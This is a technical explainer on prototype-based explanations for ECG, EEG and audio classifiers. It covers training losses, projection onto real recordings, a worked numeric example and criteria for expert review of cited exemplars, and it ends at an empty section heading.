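# Prototype-based explanations for ECG, EEG and audio classifiers: judging whether the cited examples make sense to experts

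## What it means for a classifier to explain itself by example

A prototype-based classifier is a neural network that labels a new recording by comparing it with a small set of stored examples. Along with the label, it can display a similar recording from its training data, which its developers offer as the explanation. Researchers have built such classifiers for electrocardiograms (ECGs, which trace the heart's electrical activity), electroencephalograms (EEGs, which trace the brain's) and sound. These explanations are appealing because doctors often reason from remembered cases and experts can inspect a past case, but it is harder to establish whether that case really accounts for the label.

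*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one such explanation. The classifier labelled a test recording, ECG 3908, as an anteroseptal myocardial infarction, a heart attack in the front wall of the heart and the wall between its two lower chambers. To explain the label, it showed ECG 17381, a recording from the training data. It highlighted a window of about 0.9 seconds on each trace and reported a similarity score of 9.09, which has no unit and is not a probability. The researchers comment that the match appears to rest on ST-segment elevation, a raised stretch of the trace just after each main spike, in the leads over the front of the chest. A cardiologist would look for this sign, but the comment is the researchers' own interpretation of the two traces. The software's output did not identify ST elevation.

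The network first turns each stretch of ECG into an embedding, a long list of numbers. It then compares the embedding with its prototypes, which are stored vectors, each tied to one diagnosis. The prototype behind this prediction, number 80, is tied to anteroseptal infarction. During training, a step called projection replaced this prototype with the embedding of a real piece of ECG 17381, so that the software can show that piece, called the exemplar.

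### The three signals

A standard ECG has 12 leads, each showing the same heartbeat from a different angle: six from electrodes on the limbs and six, V1 to V6, from electrodes across the chest. Each beat begins with the P wave, a low bump that appears as the upper chambers contract. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows as the lower chambers contract, and then the broader T wave appears as they recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment joins the QRS complex to the T wave. Cardiologists use these features to make diagnoses. For example, a long PR interval suggests a conduction delay between the upper and lower chambers, and a shifted ST segment suggests ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

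Some diagnoses depend on rhythm and others on the shape of the waveform, so they need different kinds of exemplar. Sethi and colleagues trained on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs with 71 possible labels. Two physicians sorted the labels into 16 that concern rhythm, 52 that concern shape, and 3, including electrolyte disturbance, that need every lead for the full ten seconds. An irregular rhythm cannot be seen in a single beat, so its exemplar has to be a whole recording, and the stored vector behind it is a whole prototype. ST elevation can be seen in less than a second if the reader has several leads at once, so a part prototype, which stands for a short stretch of the recording, is enough.

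An EEG is a grid of channels by time, with one channel for each electrode or pair of electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists look for spikes (formally, interictal epileptiform discharges, or IEDs), which are brief, sharp events between seizures that support a diagnosis of epilepsy. They also look for periodic patterns, in which discharges of similar shape recur at nearly regular intervals. Blinks, muscle activity and poor electrode contact also appear in the recording. Ma and Wang (2026) warn in *EEG-Xplain* that a model could classify accurately just by detecting uneven electrode contact, which no clinician would accept as evidence about a brain.

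For sound, most people work from a spectrogram, an image with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and intensity shown as brightness. A steady whistle appears as a horizontal line and a hand clap as a vertical one. Sound exemplars have an advantage over ECG and EEG exemplars because the user can also play them.

### What a saliency map leaves out

The more common kind of explanation for such signals is a saliency map, a heat map over the input that marks the parts that most influence the model's output. It is usually computed after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. Many methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly.

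Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the evidence is, not how the network used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. On an ECG, a red patch over the ST segment would fit a network that responds to ST elevation equally well as one that responds to electrical noise in that stretch. A cited example at least gives the reader two traces to compare and a known label for one of them.

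There is also reason to doubt that the maps are accurate on ECGs. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 gradient-based methods to four ECG classifiers, added up the results over many heartbeats, and measured how much of the relevance fell where a reader should look according to clinical guidelines. For ischemia, that is the ST segment, where 38.1% of the relevance would fall by chance. One established method put 4.6% there, while a modified version of it put 63.8% there on the same classifier. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one of the four conditions.

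This happens partly because several of these methods multiply the gradient by the input value. The ST segment lies close to the baseline, where the value is near zero, so the product is small even when the output depends strongly on that segment. The methods assign the relevance to the tall QRS spikes instead. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the related problem that importance values often collapse when the trace crosses the baseline.

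Gumpfer and colleagues measured agreement with guidelines, so a low score does not by itself prove that a method is wrong. The classifier might really depend on the tall spikes. But explanations of the same classifier scored 4.6% and 63.8%, and a clinician could hardly rely on both. Jang and Jo (2026), in *ExECG*, also found disagreement when they applied six methods to a single ECG in a test for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder in which the P wave disappears. Four of the methods highlighted the P wave, and two highlighted something else.

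### The argument for models that are readable by design

Rudin argues that any separate explanation added to a model after the fact must be wrong somewhere, and that its users have no sure way of knowing where. If it agreed with the model everywhere, it would be the model, and there would be no need for both. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while misdescribing how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is a model of criminal reoffending that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions well while describing a calculation the model never performs.

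The remedy is to restrict the model's form until people can read its own calculation, and for images Rudin points to prototype networks. Their last step is a weighted sum:

score for a diagnosis = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the similarity score between the new recording's embedding and one prototype, and each w is the learned weight of that prototype for that diagnosis. Anyone with the numbers could check the sum by hand. Rudin concludes that the prototypes and their weighted similarities are the model's actual computation, not a substitute produced by a second model.

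Rudin denies that making a model interpretable has to reduce its accuracy. A finite data set usually allows many different models that perform about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably contains one that people can understand. This isn't guaranteed, but ProtoECGNet performed about as well as the conventional networks that Sethi and colleagues compared it with. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) make the same case for medicine in general in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*. They value prototypes for showing which past patients the current patient resembles, which a list of important features cannot do.

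Everything readable in the sum comes after the embedding, which an ordinary deep network produces. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, point out that two inputs can have similar embeddings without sharing anything a person would notice. They trained prototype networks on bird photographs after saving the pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The networks matched compressed test photographs to sensible-looking exemplars, but the similarity scores dropped sharply when the networks were given the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same. The matches had depended partly on traces of compression, and nothing in the display showed this. Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototype explanations over this fault, but they expect it to matter more in medical imaging, where a bad match is harder to spot than one between two birds.

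An exemplar also has many properties at once, and the similarity score does not show which of them produced the match. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) lists colour, shape, texture, contrast and saturation as candidates for a patch of a photograph. For a one-second window of ECG, the candidates include ST-segment level, QRS width, heart rate and mains hum. Researchers have known about this problem for years, but Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, still describe the similarity measure in these models as "typically unpredictable to humans". Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, add that people tend to see the resemblance they expect, which gives them a false sense of security.

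The explanation for ECG 3908 involves two separate claims. The first is that the similarity to prototype 80 entered the sum. The network's design guarantees this, whereas a saliency map offers no such guarantee. The second is that raised ST segments produced the similarity, which must be tested separately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes the same position on every model that its builders call inherently interpretable, treating the label as a claim that someone still has to verify.

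### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation behind the prediction, and plausible to the extent that it makes sense to an expert in the field, whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers harm their readers by conflating the two. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), also distinguishes them, though it calls faithfulness "fidelity". It treats usefulness separately, and an explanation is useful if people do the task better or faster with it than without it.

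An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still seem implausible to an expert. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A heat map that highlights the background looks absurd to a radiologist, but it correctly shows what the classifier relies on, which helps whoever has to repair it.

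A plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what the classifier used is more dangerous than a faithful but implausible one, because nothing about it looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. A generator trained on cardiologists' reports could write "ST elevation in V2 to V4" under every anteroseptal label, whatever the classifier had responded to.

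An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as an example invented by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A text classifier highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighting doesn't describe anything the model did, but users find highlighted content words more convincing than highlighted punctuation. They therefore accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and their performance improves.

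An explanation can also be faithful and plausible but not useful. If a cardiologist has already recognised the infarction on ECG 3908, a typical exemplar matched on the right feature only confirms what she knew and takes half a minute of her time.

Experts who approve of the exemplars can establish that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model, for instance by altering a feature of the input and recording whether the score changes. Faithfulness is usually a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Testing usefulness requires a different study, in which people make decisions with and without the exemplars, and Sethi and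 colleagues say they have not run one.

### Beside the large pretrained models of 2026

Much of the 2026 research on explaining ECG and EEG models starts from foundation models, large networks that learn general-purpose embeddings from many recordings before being adapted to a particular task. Their builders did not design them to be interpretable, so researchers explain them after training. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) examines six such ECG models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that single features will correspond to things a cardiologist measures. On 100,000 hospital ECGs, the autoencoders reconstructed HuBERT-ECG's embeddings most accurately, while the features from ECG-JEPA matched 49 standard measurements best. *CADENCE* (2026) uses the same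 technique to extract physiological concepts from a pretrained ECG model.

For EEG, Ma and Wang run several attribution methods on pretrained models and pass the results to a language model, which writes a report for an expert. They found explanations consistent with known physiology, and signs that the models may also depend on artefacts. The ECG toolkit from Jang and Jo offers saliency maps, altered ECGs that would change the prediction, and tests for named concepts, but no method that retrieves a past recording. Researchers also continue to design interpretable networks, but not all of these explain by example. *ECG-IMN* (2026), for instance, describes a network that generates importance maps as part of its calculation.

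Prototypes can in principle be combined with foundation models. Sethi and colleagues built ProtoECGNet so that a different network can supply the embeddings, and a pretrained foundation model could naturally fill that role. The weighted sum at the end would be as easy to check as before, and the foundation model would determine what makes two recordings count as similar.

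## Training a classifier to cite real recordings

A prototype network ends in a simple weighted sum. Most of the work is in training an encoder that gives similar recordings similar embeddings, and in tying each prototype to a recording that people can look at. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual procedure with ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Later researchers adapted the procedure to ECGs, EEGs and spectrograms with fairly small changes.

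### From a recording to a score

The encoder is an ordinary convolutional network without its final classification layer. It turns the input into a grid of embeddings, one for each region. ProtoPNet reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. In Sethi and colleagues' ECG classifier, the branch for waveform shape reduces ten seconds of 12-lead signal to a row of 32 positions with 512 numbers each.

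The prototype layer compares every prototype with every position in the grid. ProtoPNet takes the squared distance d² between the two vectors (the sum of the squared differences between their matching numbers) and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score rises steeply close to the prototype: if ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

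Many of the signal models use the cosine of the angle between the vectors instead:

s = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

Here z is the embedding at one position, p is the prototype, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) uses the cosine to identify birds by sound, following an image model called *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021). Sethi and colleagues multiply the cosine by a constant, which is how a match between two ECGs could score 9.09 even though no cosine exceeds 1.

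For vectors of length 1, the two formulas rank matches in the same order, because d² then equals 2 minus twice the cosine. But they space the scores very differently, which affects the final probability.

Each prototype now has a score at every position. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest, a step called max pooling, so the result measures how well the best-matching region fits but not how often the pattern occurs. One abnormal beat in a ten-second ECG could produce a high score. Sethi and colleagues average the few highest scores instead, so the result depends less on a single position. To highlight the matching region, ProtoPNet's software stretches the map of scores to the size of the input and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values.

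The final, linear layer computes the weighted sum for each class, called the logit. ProtoPNet initially sets the weight between a prototype and its own class to 1, and the weights to all other classes to −0.5. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Because a recording can contain several bird species at once, Heinrich and colleagues instead convert each logit to a probability separately. They also connect each prototype only to its own class and forbid negative weights, so a match can only count in favour of a species.

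The original ProtoPNet does not require positive weights, although *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part prototypes, describes them as one of its rules. Reviewers of such systems should check the actual weights, because a prediction may rest partly on what the recording does not resemble.

### Shaping the embeddings

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together and leaves the final weights at 1 and −0.5. It minimises a sum of three terms:

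loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, and the two λs set how much the other terms count. Those are the clustering loss and the separation loss:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over positions z in recording i and prototypes p of its own class

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over positions z in recording i and prototypes p of all other classes

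The clustering loss falls when every training recording has at least one region close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss falls when all of a recording's regions are far from the prototypes of other classes. Suppose a prototype for heart block, a fault in conduction between the upper and lower chambers, moves towards an ordinary QRS complex. Nearly every normal ECG contains one, so the separation loss rises and training pushes the prototype away. The separation loss would not penalise a prototype for matching an electrical artefact that occurs only in the heart block recordings.

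ECGs often have several labels, so a recording may not have a single class. Sethi and colleagues count a prototype as belonging to the recording's class if it matches any of the recording's labels.

Neither loss stops several prototypes of one class from settling on the same feature. ProtoPNet has no term against this, but many signal models add a diversity loss, usually in this form:

Div = ‖P Pᵀ − I‖²

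P is a table with one prototype per row, each scaled to length 1, so P Pᵀ contains the cosine between every pair of prototypes. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each prototype's cosine with itself, and the double bars denote the sum of the squares of the remaining entries. Two prototypes with a cosine of 0.96 contribute 2 × 0.96², or 1.84, while two at right angles contribute nothing. Heinrich and colleagues apply the penalty within each species, and Sethi and colleagues apply it across all prototypes in a branch.

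### Projection and refitting

After the first stage a prototype is only a point among the embeddings, and there may be no real recording at that point. The second stage, projection, moves it onto one:

p ← the closest z to p, among all positions in all training recordings of p's class

Models that use cosine similarity choose the z with the highest cosine. From then on, the prototype and the exemplar's embedding are the same vector. Because the search is restricted to one class, a block exemplar always comes from a recording labeled "block", although that label may be wrong.

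Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) therefore narrowed the search further in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. They had 50,697 EEG samples but let only 10,641 of them, each with votes from at least 20 raters, become exemplars.

Moving the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for recordings that the network already classified correctly, under some assumptions about how far the prototypes move. With m prototypes per class, projection lowers the correct logit, and raises any other, by at most

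m · log( (1 + δ)(2 − δ) )

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much movement the assumptions allow. The prediction is safe if the correct class leads by at least twice this amount.

This guarantee doesn't cover doubtful recordings, where a doctor most needs the explanation. The product inside the logarithm always lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class the lead has to be about 14 to 16 points. A logit that adds up ten scores of up to about 9 can have such a lead, but not on a doubtful recording. Comparing accuracy before and after projection is a simple check that includes doubtful recordings.

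In the third stage the encoder and prototypes stay fixed, and training relearns only the final weights. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ Σ |w|, over the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own

The second term pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want few predictions of the form "this is a block because it does not look normal", which are hard to illustrate with an exemplar.

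Developers can repeat the cycle. In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) train a classifier to identify which speech generator produced a clip. They project the prototypes and refit the last layer every five passes through the training data, and once more at the end.

ProtoPNet lost little accuracy on bird images under the constraints. Depending on the encoder, it scored between 3.5 percentage points below and 2.9 points above the same encoder with an ordinary final layer.

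### A worked example

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and there are two classes, block and normal. Every vector below has length 1, so the cosine between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

After the first stage, the block prototype is at (0.8, 0.6). The training data contain two block segments, A at (0.6, 0.8) and B at (1, 0). The prototype's cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with A and 0.80 with B. Projection therefore moves the prototype to (0.6, 0.8), and segment A becomes its exemplar. The normal class has one prototype, which projection has placed on a normal segment at (1, 0).

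A new recording arrives with the embedding (0.8, 0.6). It scores 0.96 on the block prototype and 0.80 on the normal one. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the logits are:

block = 1 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.56

normal = 1 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.32

Softmax gives block a probability of e^0.56 / (e^0.56 + e^0.32), which is also about 0.56, by coincidence. The user sees a block exemplar with a similarity of 0.96 out of a possible 1, but the classifier rates block only slightly more probable than normal. This is because the new recording resembles the normal exemplar nearly as well, and the probability depends only on the gap between the two classes' scores. A display with only the best match doesn't show how close the classes are, but adding the closest exemplar from the runner-up class, with its score, would.

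Before projection, the new recording matched the block prototype perfectly, and the probability of block would have been 0.57. The result also depends on which recordings are in the training set. If segment A had been missing, the prototype would have moved to segment B, both classes would have scored 0.80, and the probability of block would have been 0.5.

The choice of formula matters even more. With ProtoPNet's log-distance score and an ε of 0.0001, the same vectors score 2.60 and 1.25, and the probability of block rises to 0.88, although the embeddings and exemplars haven't changed. Refitting the weights would change the figures again, so neither a similarity score nor a probability directly measures how alike two recordings are.

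### Exemplars that a decoder draws

Before projection became standard, researchers had another way to make a prototype visible. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, paired the encoder with a decoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the input from its embedding. Feeding a prototype to the decoder produces a picture of it. Two extra losses keep the pictures sensible:

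R₁ = the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training embedding

R₂ = the average squared distance from each training embedding to the nearest prototype

A low R₁ means every prototype lies near real data, in the region where the decoder was trained. A low R₂ means every training example has a prototype nearby. On handwritten digits, the network reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for a similar network without prototypes or a decoder.

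*Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) applied this design mainly to recordings from premature babies, whose heart rate often slows (bradycardia) and whose breathing often pauses (apnoea). Clinicians spot both by eye, so the researchers trained the network on images of the waveforms. The ECG data were 15-second clips in three classes: 1,039 normal, 634 with mild bradycardia and 438 with moderate or severe bradycardia. The breathing data were about 5,300 segments of 60 seconds each. A third task used waveform images of 2,000 clips of four people speaking the digits 0 to 9.

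The exemplars came out in two forms. The decoder drew each prototype as a waveform, and the researchers also looked up the training image whose embedding lay nearest to it. Li and colleagues' method had tended to place prototypes close together or at the extremes when classes overlapped, so Gee and colleagues added a diversity loss of their own:

PDL = 1 / ( log(D) + ε )

D is the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest neighbour among the others (each pair counts once). The penalty shrinks as the prototypes spread out, and the logarithm makes it shrink slowly. The penalty works as intended only while D is above 1, because the logarithm of a smaller number is negative.

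With ten prototypes, accuracy on bradycardia rose from 92.1% without the diversity loss to 93.1% with the loss at its best setting, and fewer prototypes shared a nearest training image. On apnoea, the change from 81.4% to 82.3% was well within the variation between runs.

Two prototypes for moderate or severe bradycardia showed different events, one with gradually lengthening gaps between beats and the other with a single long pause. The network had received no labels for these subtypes. This interpretation is the researchers' own, but heart-rate thresholds define the classes, so anyone can check the gaps by measuring them.

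Adding prototypes improved accuracy but turned the drawings from almost perfect to noisy. Chen and colleagues also reject decoders because decoders fail to produce realistic pictures of natural scenes.

With a decoder, a prototype can lie in the middle of a group and show what many patients have in common without matching any one of them. But a cardiologist who notices an odd ST segment in the decoded signal can't tell whether the classifier responds to it or whether it is an error introduced by the decoder. If the prototype is instead projected onto a real recording, she can open the original record and look at the other leads, the label and perhaps the patient's later history. Being able to check the record seems more important for a system that has to justify a diagnosis, and most later ECG and EEG models have used projection.

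Heinrich and colleagues show the several training clips closest to each prototype, without using a decoder or projection. Seeing several clips makes it easier to work out which sound they share. The drawback is that the prototype vector used in the calculation doesn't come from any of them. In the worked example, the new recording would score 1.00, but the display would show segment A, whose cosine with the prototype is only 0.96.

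### How much of the recording to match

Part prototypes suit brief signs such as ST elevation, and recordings in which several things happen at once. Heinrich and colleagues cut their audio into five-second clips, which may contain several birds, insects and wind. A whole prototype made from such a clip would not show which sound had matched, or whether the match was just background noise.

Prototypes that cover a whole sample suit patterns that can't be recognised from one part of it. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023) detects interictal epileptiform discharges in one-second EEG samples and compares all the channels at once, because experts recognise a discharge partly by how it spreads across the scalp. Barnett and colleagues match entire 50-second samples, since their classes include rhythmic and periodic patterns that a short excerpt could not show.

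How much signal a prototype covers depends largely on how the developers segment the data. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) uses single heartbeats as ECG inputs, so each of its prototypes is a whole input but covers less signal than many prototypes that are only part of a longer input. When Sethi and colleagues trained on all 71 ECG labels with one type of prototype at a time, part prototypes did somewhat better than whole ones, with an AUROC of 0.914 against 0.898. Their final classifier uses both.

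For part prototypes, developers also have to choose the window length. Sethi and colleagues use 3 of the 32 positions, or 0.94 seconds, which covers about one beat at a resting heart rate of 60 beats per minute and nearly two at 120. A longer window gives the reader more context but also more features that might explain the match.

The encoder's grid limits how precisely a match can be located. Negroni and colleagues tried two depths of the same encoder on four-second clips. The shallower one produced a grid of 5 frequency bands by 26 time steps, and the deeper one 3 by 13, with each step covering about 0.3 seconds. The deeper version was more accurate (99.65%, compared with at most 98.97%) but located matches less precisely. Each position in a deep network also draws on signal from outside its own slot, so signal beyond the edges of the window highlighted as the strongest match may have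 contributed to it.

### How many prototypes, and whether classes share them

Chen and colleagues gave each bird species ten prototypes. Heinrich and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10 and 20 per species and found that the average AUROC rose from 0.88 with one to 0.90 with five, then stayed at 0.90 with 10 and 20. They chose five because more would only give people more to inspect. Five prototypes for each of 9,734 species still comes to 48,670, so nobody is likely to review them all.

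Extra prototypes can improve accuracy without appearing in many explanations. In Negroni and colleagues' classifier, six prototypes per class gave higher accuracy than one or three at the deeper setting, but for most classes a single prototype contributed the most to the great majority of predictions. Elhadri and colleagues found no established way to choose the number of prototypes. A small set is easier to read, but a larger one can capture more distinct features. Of the 53 papers in their review, 42 deal with images, four with sequences and only one with sound.

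It can make sense to give recordings with uncertain labels their own prototypes. *ProtoEEGNet* has nine classes, one for each possible number of votes from eight experts, and 12 prototypes per class, 108 in total. For a borderline case, a doctor can therefore see an example that half the experts called an IED, which reflects the uncertainty better than a textbook spike would.

Letting classes share prototypes reduces duplication. For example, several kinds of heart attack produce abnormal Q waves, so one prototype could serve them all. Barnett and colleagues share prototypes between pairs of classes because some EEG patterns seem to lie partway between a seizure and a periodic pattern.

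The argument against sharing prototypes between classes is that an exemplar no longer points to one class. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), which learns prototypes before it has any labels, cites a user study in which a shared pool was significantly harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's separate set for each class. Sharing makes most sense where experts already see the classes as overlapping, as they do with these EEG patterns.

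### A fixed bank or every training case

A small bank of prototypes may not cover a condition that looks different in every patient. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with IEDs in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*. They trained a prototype network as usual, then discarded its prototypes and final layer. The finished classifier compares a new EEG with all 12,411 training samples and averages the labels of the ten most similar (k-nearest neighbours). Each label is the share of eight experts who saw an IED in that sample.

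The switch raised accuracy from 80.2% to 81.2% and AUROC from 0.866 to 0.876. The output also tracked the experts' level of agreement much better, with R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, rising from 0.21 to 0.53. The calculation is also easier to explain, because there are no learned weights between the exemplars and the answer.

A hospital can no longer check the exemplars in advance. Two neurologists could review 108 prototypes in an afternoon and remove the bad ones, but they could not do that with 12,411 recordings, any of which might appear beside a patient's EEG. Averaging does limit the harm to the prediction, since one wrong label among ten neighbours can shift the output by at most 0.1.

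## Writing down what counts as a meaningful exemplar

Two neurologists may reject the same EEG prototype, one because she thinks the label is wrong and the other because he can't read the recording through the muscle noise. If the review form has only the question "does this look right?", the developers get two "no" answers and can't tell whether to correct the label or find a cleaner recording. The form needs separate questions about the label and the signal quality, and reviewers need to agree on them before they see any exemplars.

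### Six criteria

Six criteria address most of the objections an expert could raise. Coverage applies to all the exemplars of a class together, and the other five apply to each exemplar individually.

| Criterion | Question for the expert | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | With the label hidden, what do you see in this recording? | Any labels on the model's list, or "can't tell" |
| Representativeness | Does it show the typical or defining features of its class? | 1 (none of them) to 5 (textbook case) |
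| Signal clarity | Can you read the features you need through any noise and artefacts? | 1 (unreadable) to 5 (clean) |
| Match quality | Is this a convincing match to the new recording? | Yes or no; to compare two models: A, B, both or neither |
| Location | Before you see the highlight, which stretch would you rely on? | Start, end and channels, scored by how much of the stretch the highlight covers |
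| Coverage | Which forms of this condition should the set include? | A list, with an exemplar or a gap beside each form |

The questions on representativeness and clarity follow Sethi and colleagues, who had two physicians score ECG exemplars from 1 to 5 on each. The physicians saw the exemplar and the name of its class but no new recording, so their scores don't measure how well an exemplar matches a new recording. Song and colleagues asked about the match, using a yes-or-no question and a choice between two models. They adapted their wording from tests on photographs in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023).

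The label comes first because the other answers mean little if the label is wrong. Hiding the label also matters, because a cardiologist who has just read "right bundle branch block" will look for one. Sethi and colleagues excluded ECGs from the scores when the physicians found a label error. This is reasonable for measuring how typical the remaining exemplars are, but users would still see the mislabelled ones, so a review should report how many it excluded.

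For location, the usual measure of overlap divides the time two stretches share by the total time they cover, but it works badly here. If the expert marks a QRS complex of 0.14 seconds and the model highlights a window of 0.94 seconds around it, the overlap is only 15%, although the highlight is in the right place. A better score is the share of the expert's stretch that the highlight covers, which here is 100%. But a highlight over the whole recording would also score 100%, so the length of the highlight has to be reported with the score.

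A label may apply to only part of an exemplar. In the intensive-care EEG data that Barnett and colleagues used, raters labelled the central 10 seconds of each 50-second sample. The model compares all 50 seconds, so two samples could match on activity that the label doesn't describe.

Poor coverage is easy to overlook because a set of individually good exemplars can still miss some forms of a diagnosis. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) addresses this when building the set, by clustering ECGs and using the most central real ECG in each cluster as its prototype. This should capture the common forms of a diagnosis, but a rare form with too few ECGs to get its own cluster will have no prototype. The expert should therefore list the forms before seeing the exemplars. Song and colleagues also warn that when a class has few labelled recordings, the nearest available exemplar may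 be noisy or show only one form of a varied condition.

### What each field already requires

"Typical or defining features" is still vague, but cardiologists and neurologists have written definitions that a reviewer can use.

Right bundle branch block is a good test case for ECG. The right bundle branch is the fibre that carries the electrical signal to the right lower chamber. When it fails, the signal arrives late by a slower route, which widens the QRS complex and changes its shape. In an adult, cardiologists call the block complete if:

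- the QRS complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds;
- lead V1 or V2, on the right side of the chest, has a second upward peak, usually taller than the first (a pattern written rsR′);
- leads I and V6, which view the heart from the left, have a wide, slurred S wave, the downward deflection after the main peak.

A right bundle branch block is incomplete if the QRS has the same shape as in a complete block but lasts between 110 and 119 milliseconds. Song and colleagues accepted only complete blocks as test cases for their reviewers, and excluded incomplete ones, left bundle branch block and nonspecific conduction delays. They describe one exemplar as having the characteristic double peak in V1 to V3 and slurred S waves in the lateral leads. This description identifies a right bundle branch block, but only measuring the QRS duration can show that the block is complete.

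The measurement needs a higher sampling rate than many models use. Sethi and colleagues trained on the version of PTB-XL with 100 samples per second, where samples are 10 milliseconds apart, so a difference of one sample can separate an incomplete block from a complete one. Reviewers should measure on the 500-samples-per-second version of the same ECGs.

Experts also need to see the same beat in every lead. A standard printout shows most leads for 2.5 seconds each, one group after another, so V1 and lead I show different beats. Sethi and colleagues therefore added a cutout with all 12 leads over the highlighted 0.94 seconds, and Song and colleagues did the same.

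For interictal epileptiform discharges, the glossary of the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology has six criteria:

1. The wave has two or three phases and a pointed peak.
2. It is shorter or longer than the waves of the ongoing background.
3. It is asymmetric, rising steeply and falling more slowly, or the reverse.
4. A slow wave follows it.
5. It disrupts the background activity around it.
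6. The pattern of positive and negative voltage across the scalp points to a source in the brain.

A discharge must meet at least four of the six criteria. If reviewers tick each criterion separately, they get a score from 0 to 6 and a record of why an exemplar fell short. The display must show enough of the recording to judge every criterion. Tang and colleagues use one-second samples, which can fit a spike and the slow wave after it but show little of the background needed to judge the second and fifth criteria. Judging the sixth requires all the channels, and this criterion is the most likely to expose an artefact from a single loose electrode, because a source in the brain normally affects neighbouring electrodes too.

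No equivalent standard covers every sound from birdsong to sirens, but three checks work for most discrete sounds. The first is the type of call or event. One species may have a song, a contact call and an alarm call that look nothing alike on a spectrogram, so a song is a poor match for an alarm call even when the species is right. The second is the frequency range, which is often easy to check. A bittern booms at less than 200 hertz, while a goldcrest sings at around 7,000. The third is whether the reviewer can separate the target from its background by eye and by ear.

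For sound, the label question should be about the highlighted part rather than the whole clip, since a clip labelled "goldcrest" may also contain a robin, and the highlight may be on the robin. In tasks such as speaker recognition, the evidence may run through the whole clip, so asking for its exact location makes less sense.

### One block exemplar, criterion by criterion

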